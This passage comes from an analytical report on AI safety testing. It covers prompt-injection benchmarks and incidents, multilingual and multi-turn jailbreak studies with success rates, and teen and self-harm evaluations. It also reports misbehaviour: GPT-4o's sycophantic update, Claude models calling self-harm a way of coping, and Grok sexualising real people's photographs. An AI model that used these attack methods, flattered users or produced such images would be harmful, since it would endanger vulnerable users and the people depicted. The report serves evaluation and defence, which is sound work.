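Astra's failure rate fell about 18-fold from its predecessor's on OpenAI's internal test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about 3.5-fold per attempt if attempts are independent. The choice of attacker is probably an important reason for the difference. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models to resist injection. Gray Swan's attacks came from people competing against many companies' models.

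This rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's training produced a real improvement that carried over only partly to outsiders' attacks. The internal figure helps show whether training against GPT-Red is working, while the Gray Swan result is more relevant to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

### Injection outside the laboratory

Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed theft, but it shows that the threat has moved beyond researchers' demonstrations.

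In the clearest recent case, Alibaba Cloud admitted in December 2026 that it had sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop sending them. The attempt to get private data resembles some of Gray Swan's scenarios, but a red team that imagines only anonymous scammers might never consider an attack by a large cloud provider.

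Researchers have found many more routes for prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack involved Anthropic's Chrome extension, and another involved poisoned memory, where an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory in 2024. Gray Swan's competition gave the agent a single turn, so it couldn't test whether an injection would affect later conversations.

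None of the 51 misuse cases counted earlier had prompt injection as its main harm, but this is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so checks on suspicious accounts may find nothing. A successful attack may also leave the user with a normal-looking answer, so the person most likely to report the problem might never know it happened.

Agents increasingly read email, websites and shared code, which all contain text from strangers, so the tested surfaces are plausible targets. There aren't enough confirmed attacks to show whether testing is balanced correctly among them. Memory and trusted suppliers look like the clearest gaps, at least in the public benchmark.

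Some defences withstand ordinary attackers. In *26th June 2026*, Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people failed about 6,000 times to hijack an assistant that read their emails. Willison thinks the labs' training makes injection much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

### What public scores do to testing

Buyers have a direct interest in comparing these results because their own data is at risk. VentureBeat argued that security teams can use published rates for each surface when deciding what to buy. That could reward companies for doing more testing, or at least for publishing more of it.

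A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four surfaces with Opus 4.8, OpenAI for one with GPT-5.5, and Google for none with Gemini 3. By September, OpenAI had dropped its old test of connected services because recent models scored too well on it. Its Astra card included Gray Swan's results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Competition for customers may have encouraged this change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

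The danger is that labs will work on whatever the score measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom argued of teachers. Gray Swan gives each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. These attacks help a lab repair weaknesses, but the lab could also use them to improve its score without learning to stop other attacks.

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make agents more secure either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A bigger collection may just repeat one attack, and such repetition also makes prompt counts misleading.

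Updating the benchmark makes it harder to game. In August, TechFeed reported that attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On September's larger version, it was 4.8%. The September results also included fallbacks for the first time, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would have been overconfident in the model.

Changing the attacker had a much larger effect. When Opus 5 could reason first, the older Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against it in coding, and the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic could easily have published only the lower figure, but it published both and plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. This is good evidence that the company isn't only trying to report a low success rate.

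A company that uses agents only for coding, or one that needs them to operate a desktop, still can't learn much about its own risk from a single score such as Fable 5.1's 1.0%. The score also excludes protections such as auto mode. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted material away from the decisions that control them. A company that makes its product safer in this way gets little credit on a benchmark that compares models, even though its customers would benefit.

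Larger contests can supply new attacks if enough capable people enter. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes, seven and a half times the earlier amount. Its sponsors include Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2.

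Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. Tricking a chatbot took little technical knowledge, and the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent requires more skill, so Gray Swan has added beginner challenges and training certificates. A few skilled people probably disproportionately influenced the earlier competition's results too. Models could appear to become safer simply because some of these people lost interest.

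## Languages other than English

Good testers are even harder to find when they must also be fluent in the language they are testing. Anthropic ran its single-turn safety tests of Fable 5.1 in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These tests, which each consist of one request and one reply, covered 16 policy areas. They left out Spanish, Bengali, Portuguese, Indonesian and Urdu, each of which has roughly 200 million speakers or more.

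The same system card reports how well the model answers knowledge questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Another knowledge test covers English and ten Indian languages. Of those Indian languages, only Hindi is also in the safety tests. Anthropic therefore has evidence that Fable 5.1 can answer exam questions in Tamil, but these safety tests don't show whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language.

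Cost explains part of the difference. Both knowledge tests are multiple choice, so the right option stays the same after translation and a program can mark the answers. A reply to a dangerous request may run to several paragraphs, and somebody has to judge whether it helped the person asking. Commercial value probably matters too, since a good knowledge score in Tamil helps sell the product in southern India.

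### One score for seven languages

Anthropic's September card combines the results for the seven languages, so readers can't check whether Fable 5.1 did much worse in one of them. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. If each language supplied the same number of requests, the API figure could reflect 97.1% in six languages and 80% in the seventh. A gap that large is unlikely, because Anthropic found only minimal differences among the same languages when it tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026.

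Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advises against this kind of pooling. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published eight weeks before the Fable 5.1 card, recommends reporting results by language, kind of harm and method of attack. The advice concerns tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the reasoning applies just as well to fraud or self-harm.

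Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards something harmful, but its description of those tests doesn't list any languages. The omission matters because recent research suggests that long conversations are now much more dangerous than single translated requests.

### Why a refusal may not carry over

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and when they do, they cover only a handful of widely used languages. Much of the English safety training still carries over to other languages, as Microsoft found with Phi-3.5, because a model represents similar requests in similar ways across languages. This similarity is weaker for languages that appear less often in the model's training data.

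*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examines how models internally represent jailbreak attempts in low-resource languages. A model turns each request into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier researchers had found that moving this point in one particular direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks in these languages don't lie far enough in that direction. The model still has a working refusal mechanism, but these requests don't trigger it.

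The study tested 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much text is available in each. In every model, safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers. A sudden drop is harder to catch than a steady decline, because a company that tests only languages with plenty of text may see little sign of it.

The classifiers around a model can have gaps of their own. A filter trained mainly on text in one language may miss a message that mixes two, even if the model understands it. The Forum says it is unclear whether weaker results outside English come from the models, the classifiers or both. Testers therefore need to examine the model and the finished product separately to learn whether the model needs more safety training, the product needs a better classifier, or both. Anthropic ran its seven-language tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the results can't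 show whether those safeguards work equally well in Hindi and English.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that machine translation alone could get harmful requests past GPT-4's refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research since then, reports their success rates as 79% in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones. The 79% is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the low-resource languages tested. In Zulu, the most effective single language, the rate was about 53%.

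Plain translation has since become much less effective. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested 47 harmful requests on seven commercial models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Those rates represent only about eight and six harmful answers, so they are imprecise.

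Marx and Dunaiski compare these results with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023, which exaggerates the improvement. The older figure comes from a study by Deng and colleagues, who tested harmful questions in other languages both on their own and with an added instruction meant to break the model's safeguards. The 83.49% is from the tests with the added instruction, where the rate for English was also high.

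Attacks spread over longer conversations still worked very well. Marx and Dunaiski used a script and machine translation to run 55 conversations from a collection that had already gotten past other models' safeguards in English. Native speakers then held their own versions of the conversations with three of the models, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Scripted conversations | People adapting to the replies |
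|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

*Share of conversations that produced a harmful answer*

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because the scripted isiZulu and isiXhosa conversations often produced nonsense and native speakers got better results. Translation probably does matter, but it can't explain the whole improvement. The success rate in English, which needed no translation, also rose by 15 points, more than in either isiZulu or isiXhosa, because people who can adapt are better attackers than a script.

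Success rates also varied widely between testers, ranging in isiZulu from 29% for one native speaker to 79% for another. A company that hires one fluent tester per language could easily attribute a result to its safeguards when it reflects that tester's skill.

### Models that fail most in English

In the largest recent comparison, English was not always the safest language. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million replies to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. Harmful answers were most common in English in 22 of the 61 configurations.

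Every configuration of xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's model followed this pattern, as did two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were more often at their worst in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer only because it misunderstood the questions, but only 2.2% of replies were due to misunderstanding. They also found 22 such configurations on a second set of prompts, this time with more GPT models and fewer Grok ones. They can't yet explain the pattern.

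A raw success rate mixes several causes, so the team adapted a method that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. Their model estimates the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the AI model's general ability to resist harmful requests, and δ adjusts it for the language. Three terms measure difficulty: β is how hard the prompt is to resist in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language overall, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in that language. α reflects how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

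If α is 1 and an AI model's ability exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2 in English, the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If the only change in Javanese is a τ of 1, that chance falls to 73%. A company could miss this drop if the model did slightly better on many other prompts.

The biggest gaps of this kind were in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts had a τ larger than the language's overall effect, and in Swahili 34% did, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. These gaps were also more common for theft, property crime and weapons than for abstract subjects such as discrimination. One possible reason is that models link physical ideas less reliably across languages.

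Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some outliers. One prompt about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming it up. Native speakers also found cultural problems in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps. Some of these mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language.

The gap has therefore narrowed for simple translated requests, and for some developers it has reversed. It remains for the least-resourced languages, for some physical crimes and probably for stronger jailbreaks. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* also cites a study of 12 Indian languages in which safety worsened steadily as the amount of available text fell. That study found that asking for replies in a fixed data format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks, so refusal counts can also be misleading.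 All these tests predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and many of the models tested were small and cheap.

### What government testers learned

Nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have jointly tested models in ten languages through their AI safety institutes and government offices. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) summarises the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

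The testers started with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations, with native speakers checking the machine-translated ones. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model graded the answers, then people fluent in each language graded them again. When the two grades differed, the testers used the human one.

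On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean or Swahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

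The disagreements between graders may be the most useful result.

| Language | Grades on which the AI and human reviewers disagreed | Among the seven languages in Anthropic's safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | No |
| Telugu | 15.0% | No |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Yes |
| Farsi | 8.9% | No |
| French | 8.3% | Yes |
| Korean | 6.7% | Yes |

*The other four languages, including English, had disagreement rates of 5% or less.*

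Japanese has plenty of text for training, yet it had the highest error rate. The AI grader's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. An error rate close to 19% could hide a real safety gap of 10 points, or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist. Newer graders seem better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with human reviewers about whether an answer was safe in 93 to 97% of cases, though the reviewers relied on Google Translate for most of the languages.

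The institutes' results are weaker evidence about today's safeguards. Both models date from 2024, most languages had few reviewers, and Vij and colleagues report a single run for each. The exercise also included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks, with translations into Japanese and Korean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew lessons about method from this part, but its summary doesn't include scores for each language.

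Singapore has also tried a more open approach. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages”* describes a separate red-teaming challenge that a Singaporean government agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised in November and December 2024. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they produced over 1,000 successful examples. Participants could look for insults and assumptions that a translated English test would not contain, although their results are harder to compare between countries.

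### Attackers who switch languages

An attacker doesn't need to speak a language to use it, because translation software can handle both the request and the reply. A language's usefulness to attackers therefore depends on how weak the safeguards are in that language, as in Varian's weakest-link model, and little on how many people speak it.

If a harmful request had an independent 1% chance of getting through in each language, trying it in seven languages would succeed about 7% of the time, and trying it in 42 would succeed about 34% of the time. Refusals aren't independent in practice, so the increase would be smaller, but even an obscure language gives an attacker another chance.

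The Forum suggests full testing in a few priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. Companies would choose the priority languages partly by number of speakers and partly by where dangerous groups operate. The Forum recommends wider coverage for jailbreaks because attackers can use any language.

Testing in more languages would be expensive for the most dangerous subjects. A tester might need to know both virology and Telugu, and each additional translator could leak sensitive material. Export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts. These are good reasons to test biology and cyberattacks in fewer languages than fraud or harassment, but they don't justify leaving out a language as widely spoken as Spanish.

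Switching languages also has drawbacks for the attacker. Models tend to follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, and a translation error could ruin a laboratory procedure. This makes these languages a poor choice for someone who needs weeks of precise technical help. But the protection is accidental and will weaken as models improve. Fable 5.1 already averages 94.0% on the knowledge test in 42 languages.

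The misuse cases counted earlier don't suggest that attackers rely heavily on this trick. They did involve a French-speaking activist, a Chinese-speaking group and several Russian operations, so French, Mandarin and Russian are sensible choices for Anthropic's tests. The absence of Farsi from the seven languages is harder to justify, because Iranian operators appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports. However, an operator's nationality doesn't show which language they typed in, and threat reports would be more useful to testers if they included the language.

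Prompt injection gives companies a commercial reason to test languages in which they have no customers. The Forum warns that screening designed mainly for English can miss instructions hidden in foreign text on a web page. The victim may be an English-speaking customer who never notices the foreign text.

### People who simply speak another language

A Swahili speaker who asks a chatbot for advice can encounter harmful content without trying to evade its safeguards. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary users were about three times as likely to encounter such content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The more speakers a language has, the more people could be hurt. But the allocation model predicts that companies will neglect a language with few paying customers, however many people speak it.

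Most multilingual tests also measure the wrong thing for these users. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating safety as a simple choice between refusing and complying. Someone with a dangerous belief about an illness may never ask for anything a model should refuse, but they need the model to disagree with them clearly and in language they understand.

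The government testers saw several failures that a count of refusals would miss. A privacy question in Telugu produced an answer that switched into English and included an invented biography of a film star. In Farsi, the models offered reasons and legal alternatives when they refused, but reviewers found the information worse than in English. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions.

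Tone can also vary by language. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions in English and Russian. Some of this variation may be politeness, since French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers can find a blunt refusal rude. But affirming users is risky when they are wrong about something important. Hindi and Arabic are both among Anthropic's seven languages, so the company is well placed to test whether the extra warmth makes Claude less willing to correct people.

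### A comparison with social media

Social media companies faced the same choice earlier. According to a leaked document reported by the New York Times in October 2021, Facebook devoted 87% of the time it spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only about 10% of its daily users. Facebook therefore spent at least 60 times as much time per user on the United States as on other countries.

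Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The objection is fair, and the figures are split by country rather than by language. Still, Facebook would need a very large number of outside fact-checkers to close a gap of that size.

The European Union now requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each of its official languages. In its first report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 for English, 81 for German and 52 for French. A German user can see from these counts that there is a problem and ask the company about it. The counts don't show the moderators' skill or workload, and they leave out languages such as Arabic and Turkish that millions of people in Europe speak. AI companies could similarly publish how many people test and grade their models in each language, despite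 the small risk of helping attackers.

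## Teenagers, people in distress and people shown in generated images

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question and need different answers. Advice on skipping meals may be harmless to an adult planning a religious fast but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder. The teenager isn't an attacker, so a red team that imitates only criminals won't test for the teenager's case. It may also overlook people who don't use the product, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger gives to an image generator.

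OpenAI had to deal with users in distress throughout 2025. At the end of the year, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, faced an outcry over how its chatbot Grok was altering photographs of real people.

### The over-flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly noticed that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged people to act on anger or doubt. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

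On May 2, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what went wrong. The new version had done well on the company's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had made the problem worse.

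OpenAI could measure how much users liked the model but not its testers' unease, so it went by what users liked. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem with a teacher who is paid by test scores and neglects what the tests don't measure. OpenAI promised that in future it would treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to delay a launch, even when the test scores looked good.

### What OpenAI tested before the lawsuits

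OpenAI was already testing how its models responded to prompts about self-harm, and its system cards reported how often they refused. The August 2024 card for GPT-4o also warned that people might come to rely on the model emotionally. Early testers had spoken to it as though they had formed a bond. But OpenAI left emotional reliance for further study, and the self-harm scores came mainly from short exchanges.

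Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had used ChatGPT for much longer. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the over-flattering update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents sued on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family argues that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent them to a person for review, and that it used this kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is much easier to recognise a request for song lyrics than to judge a conversation with someone in distress, and cutting that person off could itself do harm. Human review would have avoided some of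 that difficulty, though, and the allegation fits the allocation model well, because copyright owners can sue for a great deal of money.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In November 2025 it told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

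Whether or not the court accepts this defence, it raises a problem for testing. A test that scores each reply by whether it points the user to help would give a high score to a conversation with 100 such replies, even if other replies were dangerous. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

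### What OpenAI added afterwards

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the lawsuit and launched them on September 29. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs of acute distress. The controls help only if the parent knows about the teenager's account and the teenager agrees to link it.

The lawsuit was only one of the reasons for these changes. OpenAI had already announced break reminders in early August, when it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

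On October 27, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in the first group, 560,000 in the second and 1.2 million in the third, though the groups may overlap.

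The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Roughly one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with 800 million users will have many such users even if it causes no distress. OpenAI also warned that conversations like these are hard to detect and that its estimates could change. The shares are small enough that a random review of conversations could easily miss these users.

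OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's answers. On a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, it judged 91% of the new model's answers appropriate, up from 77% for the version of GPT-5 launched in August. The clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so no test of this kind can be very exact. After families had started suing, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

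### The six tests for users under 18

The September 2026 Astra card contains a separate set of tests for teenagers. OpenAI covers six subjects:

- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance
- sexual content
- gore
- age-restricted goods and services, together with dangerous challenges and activities

The tests use some of the hardest examples from production, including adversarial ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had also built the rules for teenagers into the model's later training. If a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model shouldn't engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

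OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, so the scores cover only teenagers the system has recognised. Suppose the system recognises 90% of teenagers and answers 98% of their hardest questions safely, but only 80% when it mistakes a teenager for an adult. The overall rate for teenagers would be 96.2%, and more than half of the unsafe answers would go to the 10% it missed. OpenAI's six scores would not include those answers. Testing the age predictor matters as much as testing the model, and a red team should test both together.

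OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It runs some of these tests with a safeguard it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This testing is a direct response to the weakness of short tests, and Astra's results improved here too.

A case from Lebanon shows how hard such signs can be to spot. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died after using ChatGPT, and his father has sued. The father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he believes these exchanges convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer. A search for alarming words would probably have missed much of that vocabulary.

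### The lawsuits as of December 2026

The Raine case is now part of a much larger group. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). California has since brought the state cases together before one court in San Francisco. The proceeding also covers suits from Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families.

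Many of the people in the ChatGPT product liability cases were adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the first cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so tests for under-18s would not have applied to them.

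A related case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding separately. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they weren't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little testing and used sycophancy to keep people engaged. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day, including the Habib case.

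As of December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible. The lawsuits have already made the company bear more of the harm, since it has to pay lawyers and answer questions about its testing whatever the verdict. But a company could respond to suits over false safety claims either by testing more or by promising less.

### The gap between the API and the app

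A company can fix a problem in its own app and leave it in the model that other companies buy. Anthropic's September card has the clearest figures on this. To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user, and the new model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

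| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% | 88% (±5) | 98% (±2) |

*Share of long conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, with error margins in percentage points*

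Every model did better on claude.ai. For self-harm, Fable 5.1's gap is 34 points, which is very unlikely to be chance even after allowing for both error margins. The margins are wide because the test is small. If they are the usual 95% margins, the 60% figure is consistent with only about 47 independent conversations. That is enough to detect a gap this large, but not to show whether Fable 5.1 is really better than Fable 5.

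The table doesn't show that Claude handles child safety better than self-harm, because the two subjects have different scoring rules. Much of the child safety testing concerns adults who might exploit children, whereas OpenAI's tests for under-18s concern teenagers using the product themselves. Anthropic allows only adults to use claude.ai, but that rule won't keep every teenager out.

A conversation can fail even if Claude gives no dangerous instructions. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. The same replies discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to other people, but these remarks are still worrying because someone looking for a reason not to call a helpline might remember only them.

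Testing only single messages would have missed nearly all of this. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 that way, it gave harmless answers 99.3% of the time through the API and 100% on claude.ai. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, the chance of a conversation with no failures would drop to 60% only after about 73 replies. Unless the test conversations were extremely long, either Claude must have become more likely to make a mistake as the conversations went on, or the simulated users must have been much harder to handle than the single messages.

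Anthropic ran all these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as probes that check conversations as they happen, so a real product built on the API may do better than 60%. But some of those safeguards are offline monitoring, which finds a bad conversation only after it happens. That helps Anthropic prevent later ones but may come too late for the first user.

Most of the measured difference comes from claude.ai's standing instructions, known as its system prompt. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a warning to it against describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem. In June, Anthropic had found that Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had largely dealt with this by changing the same prompt. A company whose product ran on the API would not have received either change automatically.

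Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lower figures, which make its model look much worse. The company tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. If it had reported only the results from its own app, other companies would have had no warning.

### Who is responsible when another company builds the app

Anthropic's usage policy requires business customers that serve minors to follow additional safeguards. For other products whose users may be in distress, Anthropic encourages developers to add protections comparable to its own but does not require them. This guidance appears on page 68 of a system card, which a small company building a homework helper or a diary app on Claude may never read.

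Anthropic could make the safer instructions the default and let customers remove them. This would take very little work, since the text already exists, and it would protect users whose app builder hadn't thought about the problem. Customers should be able to remove the instructions because their needs differ. A crisis charity may need Claude to discuss self-harm in more detail than a shopping assistant should, and a novelist's writing tool has different needs from both.

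One early case raised the question of the supplier's responsibility. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. A federal judge in Florida let that claim proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never established whether a supplier has to pay damages.

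Until courts answer that question, the allocation model predicts that the AI developer and the app builder will each have less reason to test than a single company that did both jobs. The developer can expect the app builder to bear some of the loss, while the app builder may assume that the developer has already tested for self-harm. The developer also knows where its AI fails, but the app builder is more likely to know that half the app's users are 14.

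### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI in 2025. In late December of that year, X introduced a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People soon began replying to women's photographs with requests to show the women in bikinis or less clothing. Grok often complied and publicly posted the edited pictures, including some of children, where the people shown and everyone who knew them could see them.

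The people making these requests were xAI's users, and some paid for a subscription. Most of the people pictured had no part in the transaction, so the harm to them was almost purely external. They couldn't cancel a subscription in protest, and leaving X wouldn't stop others from uploading their photographs.

Researchers could estimate the scale because Grok had posted so many of the images in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. It used AI to help classify the sample, and estimated from the results that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

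The estimate for children comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. The nonprofit didn't examine the original photographs or the requests. Its figure of 3 million includes any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, so some of those pictures may show invented people or people who asked for the edit.

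The New York Times separately estimated that, of 4.4 million images over nine days, at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, an average of more than two a second. The nonprofit's share was about 65%, but it also included images of men and children.

### What xAI had disclosed about testing

xAI's model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, from August and November 2025, covered refusals, jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, dishonesty and sycophancy. Its risk framework likewise focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. None of these documents reported a test of whether Grok would undress someone in a photograph.

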